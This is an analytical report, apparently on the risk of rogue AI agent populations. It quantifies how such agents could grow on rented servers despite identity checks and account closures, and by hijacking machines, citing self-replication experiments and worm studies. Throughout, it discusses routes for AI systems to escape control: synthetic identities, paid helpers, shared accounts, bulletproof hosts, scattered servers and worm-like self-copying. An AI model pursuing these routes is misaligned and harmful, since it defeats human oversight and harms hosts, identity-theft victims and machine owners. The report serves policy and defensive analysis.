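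An agent has no legal identity, so any account that passes an identity check has to be in the name of a person or a company. The person may be a willing helper, a victim of identity theft, or invented. Fraud investigators call an invented customer a synthetic identity, which usually combines real and false details.

Identity checks could limit growth in a way that hardware does not. A population can copy its weights and files any number of times, but if a firm allows only one account per person, opening a hundred accounts there requires a hundred identities. Company accounts are less restrictive because one company can rent many servers.

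### Why banks check and cloud companies mostly do not

Governments make banks identify customers because criminals need banks to move and hide money. In the United States, the main law dates from 1970, and rules from 2003 specify what information a bank must collect and verify for each new account. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, extended them to cryptocurrency exchanges in 2019.

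Cloud companies have no comparable tradition. In 2021 the US Commerce Department asked what they required of new customers. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, reports that respondents described no common standard but said companies normally wanted an email address and a payment method. A cloud company benefits from the bank's check on the cardholder if it accepts only cards, but not if it accepts cryptocurrency from a self-held wallet.

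In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that export controls did not apply to selling computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre could therefore rent foreign customers remote access to chips that it would have needed a licence to ship to them.

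### The 2024 proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for customers of American cloud companies. The checks would apply to any service on which customers can run their own software, including free trials. There is no minimum rental size, so the rule would cover an agent that rented a single GPU for an afternoon.

Every new customer would have to give the company a name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment. The company would also record the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. It would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, but it could choose its own methods as long as they produced a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Each company would have to decide in advance when to refuse or close an account it could not verify, and whether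 the customer could use the account while it was still trying.

The largest gap in the proposed rule is that companies would not have to verify American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether the data it proposed to require would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones. American resellers would have the same duties as the original provider, and providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified foreign customers. The rule would not cover the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies. A company could also apply for an exemption if it followed approved security practices.

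The department has proposed the rule but not put it into force, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The proposal rested on two executive orders, one that President Trump signed in January 2021 on malicious use of cloud services and one from October 2023 on AI. Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, but not the 2021 order.

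The 2023 order was the basis for a separate duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. That duty would not have applied to a population that only ran a downloaded model. The order initially set the threshold for training at 10^26 operations, which would take one eight-H100 server about a thousand years.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks that would also apply only to very large customers. Providers would identify customers whose use of computing passed a high threshold, keep records on them and report high-risk cases to the government, which would adjust the threshold over time. This is a sensible way to find companies training the most advanced models without burdening everyone else, but a rogue population renting one server at a time would remain far below the threshold.

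### Rules on remote access to chips

The main US rule on rented computing since the agent incidents of summer 2026 also has a high threshold and is aimed at China. It took effect on 19 November. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop customers from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting computing in third countries.

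The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It also covers companies whose parent company is headquartered in one of these places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers, which would cost about $50,000 a day to rent.

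The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) counts the capacity of linked sites together, so a data centre cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including who owns or controls them. Data centres cannot tell which customers have Chinese owners without asking, so the rule may lead some to question all their customers more closely. It would have almost no direct effect on a small population of rogue agents.

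Lawmakers targeted China's remote rental of chips because of its scale. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites reports that China could be renting 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely. A rogue AI population with 100 servers would use about one eight-hundredth of that computing power.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department direct authority over remote use of controlled technology. Its Senate sponsors argue that the department has no power under current law to require a licence for such use (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025). The November rule instead controls the supply of the chips. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill leaves the department to decide which countries, chips and customers to cover, so it is too early to say whether small rentals would be covered. The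 House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was awaiting a Senate vote in July. Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) still referred to a bill pending in the Senate on 17 November.

According to IAPS, the Senate version of the bill covers only rented computing infrastructure, while the House version appears to cover finished software services as well, which could include hosted AI models. Only the House version would therefore be likely to reach companies that sell model access to account-based agents. The Senate version's restrictions would apply to users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, not to anonymous users in general.

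A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Two House members introduced it in June 2026 (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). It could make companies more willing to share suspicions about a customer, but they would first need a reason to investigate that customer.

### Rules in Europe and China, and for cryptocurrency

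The EU does not generally require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires users of many online services to give their real identities, and the large Chinese cloud companies verify the real names of people who rent servers. These checks apply to rentals of any size, so they hinder small rentals more than anything now in force in the United States.

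Cryptocurrency exchanges in most large markets have to identify anyone who opens an account, even a small one. For one-off transactions, the international standard calls for checks above $1,000, which is less than two days' rent for an eight-H100 server. Countries apply the standard unevenly. From July 2027, EU law will also ban exchanges from offering anonymous accounts.

These rules apply to firms that exchange, hold or transfer cryptocurrency for others. They generally don't cover a GPU seller that accepts cryptocurrency for its own services, so a payment from a self-held wallet may reach the seller without any regulated firm checking the sender.

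| Measure | Who checks | Small rentals and resellers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud proposal (2024) | American cloud companies | Covers both, but only foreign customers need verification | Not adopted |
| US remote-access rule (2026) | Chip suppliers and data centres | Exempts small rentals; counts indirect supply | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | For the Commerce Department to decide | Undecided | Passed by the House; no Senate vote by July |
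| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Providers of large amounts of computing | Exempts small customers | Proposal only |
| Chinese real-name rules | Online service companies | Cover small customers | In force |
| Anti-money-laundering rules | Exchanges and similar firms | Cover small accounts, but not self-held wallets | In force in most large markets |

### What a check does to growth

The cost of an approved account includes the money spent on failed applications. If each application costs $500 in fees, computing and payments to helpers, and one in ten succeeds, an approved account costs $5,000 on average. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for agents.

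A population pays this cost when it adds a server or replaces one, but not when it renews an existing rental. Each surviving server pays its own next rent first, and the surplus then has to cover both rent and an account for any new server. If C is the rent for one cycle and c is the account cost per new server:

multiplication per cycle = s × [1 + (ρ − 1) / (1 + c/C)]

As before, s is the share of servers that survive the cycle. With no account cost, the formula reduces to the earlier one, ρs. The table uses the optimistic return ratio of 1.9, a 30-day cycle, a mean server life of 100 days and $15,800 in rent per cycle.

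| Servers on each account | Account cost per server | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, with no check | $0 | 61 days |
| 1 | $5,000 | 94 days |
| 20 | $250 | 62 days |

A fixed cost per account is a serious obstacle for a population that opens an account for every server, but almost none for one that puts 20 servers on each account. The larger accounts are riskier in another way, because a single decision to close one can shut down all 20 servers.

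Sellers could remove most of the advantage of large accounts by limiting how much a new customer can rent. If each account could hold only one server, a population of 1,000 servers would need 1,000 accounts instead of 50, and many more identities to open them. The accounts would cost $5 million instead of $250,000, and the doubling time would return to 94 days however the agents organised themselves.

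With one server per account, growth would stop completely only if an approved account cost about $24,800. At $500 per application, that means one application in 50 succeeds. But at a return ratio of 1.4, the top of the range for current models with constant freelance work, growth would stop at about $2,300 per approved account, which means about 22% of applications succeed.

The wait for approval usually matters less. If accounts were free, a one-week wait for each new server would lengthen the doubling time from 61 days to 67, and a one-month wait to 88. Agents on existing servers would keep earning during the wait, and they could also apply before they had saved the rent.

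Closures after sign-up have a much larger effect. If continuing identity reviews raised the share of servers closed each day from 1% to 2%, the doubling time would rise from 61 days to more than 16 months. A strict check at sign-up with no follow-up could easily slow growth less than a weaker check that continues.

A fixed cost would be a larger share of spending for account-based agents if each needed its own account. An agent that spends $39 a day on a hosted model pays about $1,170 a month, less than a quarter of the $5,000 account cost. Such agents would have a strong incentive to share accounts, which would make it easier for a model seller to stop many of them at once.

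### How well checks work

Models are getting better at tests of the steps needed to replicate, but these tests are weak evidence about real identity checks because they simplify the real tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In its earlier RepliBench tests, models could rent servers from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Newer models have done better on simplified identity tasks.

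Today's models are probably even better, since the trends report only covers models released up to October 2025. However, passing real checks hundreds of times is much harder than passing a simplified check once. A bank can compare each application with thousands of others, so it might detect a whole group of copies of one agent if their applications are similar.

Human criminals pass identity checks in large numbers. The credit-reporting company TransUnion estimated that US lenders had about $3.2 billion in outstanding credit to suspected synthetic identities in mid-2024. That is a small fraction of one per cent of the relevant lending, but lenders have more reason to check carefully than a cloud company that takes payment in advance, because they have more to lose from a false customer.

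A North Korean scheme gives a better idea of what a group could earn under other people's names. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean IT workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million over about three years. That averages about $15,500 a day, enough to rent 29 eight-H100 servers. The employers' checks failed for years, but the scheme relied on skilled human workers and a helper in the United States, whom investigators eventually found.

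Agents could also pay people for help. If helpers took a tenth of all earnings, a return ratio of 1.9 would fall to 1.71 and the doubling time would rise from 61 days to 88. Helpers might also keep the money, close the accounts or go to the police. A population that relied on dozens of helpers would be much more exposed to these risks than one that relied on a single company account.

Sellers sometimes prefer not to know who their customers are. In the fictional *Rogue Replication Timeline*, governments impose strict identity checks on cloud companies only in 2027, after rogue agents have become numerous. Companies that profit from renting to the agents oppose the checks, and many agents get past them, some with human help. One cloud company suspects that a capable AI is using its machines. Because the authorities would probably confiscate the AI without compensation, someone at the company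 sells access to the model instead of reporting it.

The story illustrates a real problem with incentives, though it is not evidence that this would happen. A seller pays for the checks and loses the income from any customer it rejects, while most of the harm from a rogue agent falls on other people. Sellers with empty servers have more reason to accept a doubtful customer, and empty servers were more common in late 2026 than in the spring.

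### The dispute over wider checks

Supporters of wider checks argue that rented servers are too easy to replace. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that foreign attackers can quickly move from one server to another, and that police cannot get a customer's identity from a reseller that never recorded it. In a press release on the 2024 proposal, the bureau also points out that other industries already have similar requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urges Congress to act against foreign users who reach advanced chips through the cloud.

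These arguments concern human attackers and foreign companies, but the point about replacement also applies to agents. If an agent needs a new identity to rent a replacement server, it has to obtain both after each closure.

Opponents doubt that the checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supports the aim of keeping foreign attackers off American cloud services but argues that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Some earlier respondents had told the department that skilled attackers would avoid identification. These objections are a good reason not to rely on identity checks alone, but a less persuasive reason to have none, because even a check that many agents pass raises the cost of each account.

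Privacy is a stronger objection. ITIF warns that collecting and sharing customer information would create new risks for the customers of American cloud companies. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, raises similar concerns about sensitive personal and commercial information. Millions of ordinary customers would have to trust more companies with their details, and the checks would wrongly reject some of them. The proposal would require companies to provide a way to correct such errors.

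The cost of identity checks to a cloud company depends mainly on how many customers it has to verify. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that a manager would need about two weeks to design an identification programme, and between half a week and two weeks for each update. This would add very little to a large cloud company's costs, but the increase might be noticeable for a small host, especially if it also had to examine thousands of low-value accounts by hand.

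Checks could also drive customers abroad. ITIF argues that the proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive, and respondents to the department's earlier consultation expected some foreign customers to leave. This is a serious concern with ordinary businesses, which can choose among many foreign hosts. Agents could move too, but China already has strict checks, and the open marketplaces that accept cryptocurrency have few suitable GPUs. If American and European hosts both adopted checks, the remaining capacity might support a small population, but fast growth would be difficult.

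Limiting the size of new accounts would avoid some of these problems. Sellers could let small customers start with light checks and require full verification only from customers who wanted more servers. Most hobbyists and small firms would never need full verification. A growing population of rogue agents would have to either pass it or open many small accounts, which would work only if sellers failed to link those accounts.

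## How quickly hosting providers find and close abusive accounts

Once an agent has paid for a server and passed any identity check, it keeps the server until the host has a reason to close the account, usually unpaid bills or complaints. An agent that pays on time and harms nobody might keep a server for a year or more, while one that defrauds or attacks people would probably lose servers within days or weeks.

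### What makes a host act

Hosts rarely look at what their customers do with rented machines. The study *Behind the Curtain* (2025) found that hosting companies monitor their systems mainly to keep them running well, not to detect abuse. Worldstream (2026), a Dutch company that rents out dedicated servers, closed or restricted nothing on its own initiative in 2025. Akamai (2026), a larger American company, also acts only when someone sends it a notice.

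Other companies look for some kinds of abuse themselves. Hostinger's *Digital Services Act* (2025) lists 6,875 actions that the company took on its own initiative in a year, 60% of them for fraud. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, acted on phishing about 82,000 times on its own initiative in the first half of 2025, twice as often as in response to reports. Phishing sites imitate real companies to steal passwords, so anyone who visits one can recognise it, but a rented server can run a language model without showing the public anything.

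In *Project repeatedly suspended*, Nash (2019) told a customer who had complained on Google's cloud forum that new accounts are more likely to be suspended because most violations come from them. Nash added that many of those violations involve deliberate fraud or customers who never meant to pay.

Some hosts also watch for unusual traffic. According to Hetzner's *Digital Services Act*, the German company checks basic information about the data its customers send, looking for scans of other networks and floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline. A language model mostly sends and receives text, which resembles neither. Its heavy GPU use wouldn't distinguish it from most other GPU customers.

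| Trigger | Quiet agent that pays its rent | Agent that earns by fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaid bill | Only if its income fails | Only if its income fails |
| Stolen payment details | No | Yes, if it pays with them |
| Complaints from victims | No | Yes, but often about an email account or website, not the GPU server |
| Unusual traffic | Unlikely | Only if it also attacks or scans other networks |
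| Police request | Only if police find it some other way | Likely in time |

Complaints may never reach the GPU host. When email providers blocked an agent's messages in Bottleneck Labs' September trial, the recipients could tell who had sent them but not where the model was running.

Police also tend to ask a host who a customer is before they ask it to close anything. Worldstream received 175 orders for information from European authorities in 2025 and none to remove content. All 49 orders that Akamai received in the first half of that year were also for information. A quick answer might help police find an agent's other servers, but the first server could stay online in the meantime.

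### From complaint to closure

A host that receives a valid complaint usually gives the customer a chance to fix the problem. Hetzner forwards the complaint with a deadline and sends a reminder if the customer does not reply. A staff member then checks the content and may block the server's IP address. Google Cloud can move faster. A reply to the forum post *Google Cloud Platform project suspended* quotes terms that gave customers 24 hours to correct a violation before a possible suspension.

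The median time to act on a notice was one day at Hostinger and two days at Worldstream, and the average at Akamai was five days. These times are short compared with how long most rentals last, so how long an abusive server stays up depends mainly on how long it takes someone to complain to the right company.

Hosting providers take no action on many complaints. Worldstream acted on 23% of the notices it received about network abuse, such as attacks and malware, and on 33% of those about spam. Across all types of notice, the most common reasons for not acting were, in order, that the material was not on Worldstream's network and that the notice did not identify it clearly enough. The volume of reports is also a problem. OVHcloud, Europe's largest host, received 3.3 million in 2024 (*OVHcloud — EU DSA transparency (hosting intermediary)*). An agent could also keep its server by replying politely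 and stopping whatever caused the complaint.

### How long abusive sites and servers last

Phishing sites disappear quickly once security companies have listed them. In *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains (web addresses) to the companies that had registered them, and the domains stayed up for an average of 70 minutes. Unreported domains lasted 61 minutes on average, probably because the registration companies already follow the security companies' lists.

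Domains take much longer to get onto a list. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that phishing domains were detected a median of 16.3 days after registration. For legitimate sites that criminals had hacked, the median was 86 days. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined about 1.5 million domains flagged between January and May 2026. Those that attackers had registered had a median age of 60 days when first detected, and 7.4% were less than a day old.

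Some scams last longer still. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) followed 5,854 domains from scam text messages and found a median lifetime of 118 days. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that malicious PDF files on rented online storage stayed up for an average of six months.

Malware control servers, which attackers use to direct infected computers, are a closer comparison because they are rented. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) used a month of daily internet scans to find servers running two programs that attackers use for this purpose. The median time online was 5 days for Cobalt Strike servers and 18.5 days for Viper servers.

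If the chance of closure is the same every day, a median lifetime converts to a daily shutdown rate as follows:

δ = ln 2 / median lifetime

| Type of abuse | Median | Daily rate (δ) | What the researchers timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike control servers | 5 days | 14% | Days online within one month |
| Phishing domains registered by criminals | 16.3 days | 4.3% | Registration to detection |
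| Viper control servers | 18.5 days | 3.7% | Days online within one month |
| Attackers' domains of all kinds, 2026 | 60 days | 1.2% | Registration to first detection |
| Domains in scam text messages | 118 days | 0.6% | Lifetime of the domain |

Illicit cryptocurrency miners use computing power in much the same way as a language model does, but there is little evidence on how long they last. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a campaign in which intruders had miners running on customers' accounts within ten minutes of getting in, but it does not report how long closure took. *VM Suspended for mining cryptocurrency* reproduces a 2018 notice in which Google suspended a free account because of four minutes of mining. Neither case shows much about how quickly providers would close an abuser's own paid account, because providers ban mining on free accounts, and when a miner runs on somebody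 else's account, the owner gets the bill and has a strong reason to complain.

### How far the comparison holds

Most of these figures concern web addresses, which a registration company can switch off while the server behind them keeps running. Attackers also often move their control servers themselves, so the rates of 14% and 3.7% include many departures that no host caused. For both reasons, the rates are too high to apply to a GPU server.

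Published lifetimes also cover only detected abuse. If half of all scam domains went undetected, the true median lifetime would be much longer than the published one.

The chance of closure also isn't constant. Half of the Cobalt Strike servers had gone after 5 days, but it took 19 days for three-quarters to go, rather than the 10 days expected at a constant rate. The daily rate therefore fell from about 14% to 5% for servers that survived the first five days. This fits Nash's remark about new accounts. A fast-growing population has proportionally more new servers, so it would lose a larger share of its servers each day than a stable population that behaved the same way.

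### The shutdown rate

No one has measured how long hosts take to close rogue agents' servers, so the ranges below are based on the comparisons above and some judgement.

| Type of agent | Daily rate (δ) | Mean server life |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on time, does lawful work, causes no complaints | 0.1% to 0.5% | 200 to 1,000 days |
| Defrauds strangers | 1% to 4% | 25 to 100 days |
| Attacks other networks from its own servers | 4% to 14% | 7 to 25 days |

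The first range is the least certain. Its upper end is just below the rate for scam text messages, which thousands of people see and can report. Its lower end allows for occasional identity reviews, mistakes and hosts that stop offering a particular machine. A reasonable middle value would be 0.3%.

For agents that commit fraud, a mid-range closure rate of 2% a day would almost cancel growth. With a return ratio of 1.9 and a 30-day cycle, growth stops when the closure rate reaches about 2.1% a day. The true rate could be lower because victims do not see the GPU server, or higher if investigators followed the payments. Crime may therefore earn more than freelance work but support slower growth.

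### Hosts that ignore complaints

A bulletproof host keeps its customers online despite complaints and, often, police requests. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised that it ignored abuse. According to the US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), Virtualine began receiving notices about illegal images on one customer's site in January 2026. Notices came from police in three countries, and Virtualine was still serving that customer in October. At such a host, the rate of shutdowns due to complaints would be close to zero.

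Governments target the hosts themselves. In October 2026 the FBI seized the main web address of Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit money that TRM Labs traced that year to the dozens of bulletproof hosts it tracks. TRM Labs cautioned that seizing an address makes a host harder to find but does not prove that its servers have stopped.

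In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, a hosting provider in St Petersburg (Willkie law firm, *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land*, 2025). Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks* reports US charges against three Russians and their hosting companies over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses. Sanctions and charges rarely take a server in Russia offline, but they make it harder for a host to buy equipment and connections from Western companies.

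It is unclear whether bulletproof hosts have many GPUs to offer. *A Bulletproof Business?* (2026) classifies advertisements for criminal infrastructure on the messaging service Telegram. Its categories for computing are general hosting, virtual servers and remote access to Windows machines, with none for GPU servers. This is only weak evidence that such hosts offer few GPUs, since GPU servers could come under general hosting. Counts of malicious servers do not help much either, because a control server can run on a very cheap machine. VPNCentral's *1,250+ C2 servers mapped across Russian hosting providers in new Hunt.io analysis* reports 1,252 control servers at 165 Russian providers, many of which may not have known about them.

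The cost of the hardware is a better reason to expect bulletproof hosts to have few GPU servers. Twenty new eight-H100 servers would cost about $6.5 million, and police could seize all of them in one raid. Most of these hosts' existing customers need websites and control servers, which bring in money without putting such expensive hardware at risk. A plausible guess is that all bulletproof hosts together could offer tens of suitable GPU servers. Those servers could help a small population of rogue agents survive, but a large one would still need ordinary hosts.

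### Accounts with model companies

An agent that runs on a company's hosted model has less privacy than one that rents a server, because the model company can search every request for signs of fraud or hacking. OVHcloud, a server host, cannot see its customers' data. An agent doing ordinary freelance work would be hard to tell from any other customer of the model company, but one planning a crime would have to describe the plan in its requests, where the company could see it and stop it.

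Closing accounts can take time. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. The ten days don't include the time before it noticed the attacks, so the accounts were active for longer in total.

Attackers have started to avoid such bans by using other people's models. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, describes an agent designed to carry out up to 100,000 actions without human approval, using AI services whose owners had left them exposed. Its operators also saved money on computing, so the case does not show how much they were motivated by fear of losing an account.

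There are no public figures from which to calculate a shutdown rate for these accounts. An account that an agent uses to commit crimes seems likely to last days to weeks. Losing an account would set an agent back less than losing a prepaid GPU server, because the agent could start again as soon as it had another account. A harder problem for a population would be that one company can apply a new detection method to all its customers on the same day.

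### Why many servers could close at once

The growth formula treats each account closure as independent of the others, but copies of one agent run the same model, so they are likely to write similar messages and make similar mistakes. They may also share a wallet, a supplier or a customer account. A clue that helps an investigator recognise one copy could therefore lead to hundreds of others.

AWS discovered the mining campaign this way, when its engineers noticed similar techniques on several customers' accounts. Agents that share an account also risk being shut down together. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* explain that when Google suspends a user, it also suspends every project that the user alone owns and shuts down whatever is running there.

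Suppose a population doubles every 61 days, and once a year a single discovery leads providers to close 90% of its servers. This raises each server's average daily chance of being closed by only about 0.25 percentage points. If those extra closures were spread evenly and independently, the doubling time would rise to 78 days. But when they happen together, the population needs 3.3 doublings, or about 200 days, to recover. That leaves about 160 days a year for further growth, so the long-run doubling time is about 136 days. If providers closed 99% of the servers, recovery would take more than a year and the population would shrink over time.

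### Whether scattered servers can all be found

Some people who study the risk think that shutting down every server that rogue agents use would be extremely difficult, even for governments working together. Agents could operate in many small groups with different hosts in different countries, and nobody would have a complete list of the servers. Human hacker groups have often survived determined efforts to eliminate them.

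If investigators have a 95% chance of finding each of 100 independent servers, they have less than a 1% chance of finding them all. To have an even chance of finding all 100, they would need about a 99.3% chance of finding each one.

Attempts to close illegal services have had mixed results. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied two waves of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, against websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. Some operators gave up, but many tried to return promptly, and they put new sites online faster after the second wave. But police had seized web addresses, which are far cheaper to replace than GPU servers.

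Limiting a population is much easier than eliminating it. If five servers out of 100 survive and the population doubles every 61 days, the agents need about 260 days to replace the other 95, which gives investigators time to look for the survivors again. Separation also has disadvantages for the agents. Groups that share no accounts or money cannot help one another after a bad month, and each has to find its own customers and hosts. Adding groups gives investigators more chances to find one, but if the groups are independent, each discovery leads to fewer servers.

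## Growth on hijacked machines instead of rented ones

An agent that takes over someone else's server pays no rent, so it can run without customers, a bank account or an identity check. The lack of income that has held back agents in every business trial so far would therefore not stop it. Growth depends instead on how fast copies take over new machines, how many suitable machines exist, and how fast owners get them back.

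### The epidemic equation

Epidemiologists have a standard equation for an infection that spreads through a fixed number of possible victims. Security researchers use the same equation for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/M)

Here I is the number of hijacked machines that run a copy of the model, and M is the total number of vulnerable machines that could run one. β (beta) is the number of machines each copy hijacks per day while nearly all of the M machines are still untouched. The growth rate, dI/dt, is the number of machines hijacked per day. The part in brackets is the share of machines not yet hijacked, so growth slows as targets run out.

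While I is much smaller than M, the population grows exponentially:

doubling time = ln 2 / β

If each copy takes over one machine a week, the population doubles about every five days. With 1,000 suitable machines, a single copy's descendants would hold half of them after 48 days and 90% about two weeks later.

β replaces ln ρ / τ in the rental formula. A population on hijacked machines would grow as fast as a rented one that doubles every 30 days if each copy took over one new machine every 43 days.

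### Tests of models that copy themselves

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models could break into deliberately vulnerable test machines and install a working copy of a model there. Four open-weight models succeeded in 0%, 13%, 19% and 33% of runs. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, the best model's rate falls from 33% to 27%.

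The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of runs, compared with 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Neither could copy its own weights, so both copied those of an open model. Since open models trail closed ones by about four months, the best open models of late 2026 would probably do much better on this test than those in the study.

In a separate demonstration, a model with 27 billion parameters spread from one machine to four in 2 hours 41 minutes by making three successive copies of itself, on machines in three countries. Each copy took about 54 minutes to make and then attacked the next machine without human help. If every copy had kept attacking new targets with the same success, the population would have doubled about once an hour. If only one in three attempts succeeded and each attempt took an hour, the population would double in a little over two hours.

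A longer chain gives more chances for something to go wrong. In repeated tests with a 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 19% on the first machine, 9% on the second and 6% on the third, although the machines had different weaknesses, which may explain part of the drop.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released a worm 15 times on an isolated, company-like network of 33 virtual machines and let every copy keep spreading. An open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU directed the worm, and each run lasted seven days. On average, the worm found weaknesses on about 31 machines per run, gained full control of 23 and started copies of itself on 20. Only 44% of its attempts to gain control succeeded, but other copies could try again after a failure.

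Most of these copies were extra instances of the agent, not new servers. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have GPUs, and a copy on any other machine had to send its requests elsewhere. In the main runs, the researchers supplied a pool of GPUs that all the copies shared. In separate tests, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts to copy the model itself.

The worm took about five days to reach half the network. It spread linearly at first, at roughly three machines a day, whereas the epidemic equation predicts accelerating early growth. A plausible reason is that each new target required hundreds of requests to the model, and new copies of the worm did not add GPUs. A doubling time calculated from these runs would therefore be misleading. A population that depends on a few GPU machines may grow linearly for a while rather than exponentially.

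### What the tests left out

Neither team tested the worm or the models against active defences. Air and colleagues' targets had no web application firewalls or intrusion detection, and each had a single simple flaw. They also held login details that real websites rarely expose. On the Toronto network, every machine had at least one weakness, none ran antivirus software, and every machine could reach every other. Many companies divide their networks to limit which machines can reach each other.

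The experiment also had plenty of targets, and Air and colleagues told their agents which machine to attack. They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Their 54 minutes is a good estimate of how long a capable agent needs once it has found an easy target, but finding one could take much longer.

The Toronto results may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Guan and colleagues left out features that would have hidden the worm, and they used a model from 2025. The worm used published information to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Fixing one flaw would therefore not stop such a worm the way it would stop one that relied on that flaw alone.

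### How fast earlier worms spread

Traditional worms have spread far faster than any AI agent. The table compares three famous ones with the two experiments.

| Worm or experiment | Machines reached | Early growth |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000, a rough estimate | No measured doubling time |
| Code Red, 2001 | About 359,000 | Doubled in about 37 minutes |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | Doubled in about 8.5 seconds |
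| Toronto worm, 2026 | 20 of 33 on average | About 3 machines a day |
| Palisade Research demonstration, 2026 | 3 | One copy every 54 minutes |

The Slammer and Code Red doubling times come from *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, though its growth slowed after the first few minutes because its own traffic filled many network connections. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted the epidemic equation to Code Red and estimated β at 1.8 machines an hour. That implies a doubling time of 23 minutes rather than 37, but either figure left people almost no time to react.

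The Morris worm spread through a much smaller internet, and nobody measured its growth systematically. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines comes from a guess that it reached a tenth of the computers then connected.

These worms had far more possible victims than an agent that needs GPUs. A worm that searches at random takes longer to find each victim when victims are rarer. If Code Red had searched at the same speed but only 1,000 machines had been vulnerable, its doubling time would have been about nine days. An agent could double faster than that by choosing its targets more intelligently than Code Red did. Still, the example shows that M affects the speed of growth from the start, as well as the point at which growth stops.

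A slower worm could also find many unprotected machines if their owners took months to repair them. Guan and colleagues point out that a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry and NotPetya worms of 2017 had been available for months before they struck. WannaCry still reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days.

### How long the weights take to copy

Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes. The 54 GB of weights in a 27-billion-parameter model are more than 130 million times as large. The minimum copying time is:

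time in seconds = size in gigabytes × 8 / speed in gigabits per second

| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 GB | 67 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 3.1 hours |

Slammer's packet would take about three millionths of a second to send at the same speed. A population of AI models therefore cannot double every few seconds on ordinary connections, however good the models become at breaking in. A machine that sends its weights to two others at once must also split its connection between them.

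Still, copying would rarely be the tightest limit. At 1 gigabit per second, it would take only 7 of the 54 minutes that each copy took in the Palisade Research demonstration, which also included breaking in, installing software and starting the model. Some of Air and colleagues' agents downloaded public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine, which makes that machine's connection speed irrelevant. Even 67 minutes is short compared with the days or weeks an agent might need to find a server with enough GPUs.

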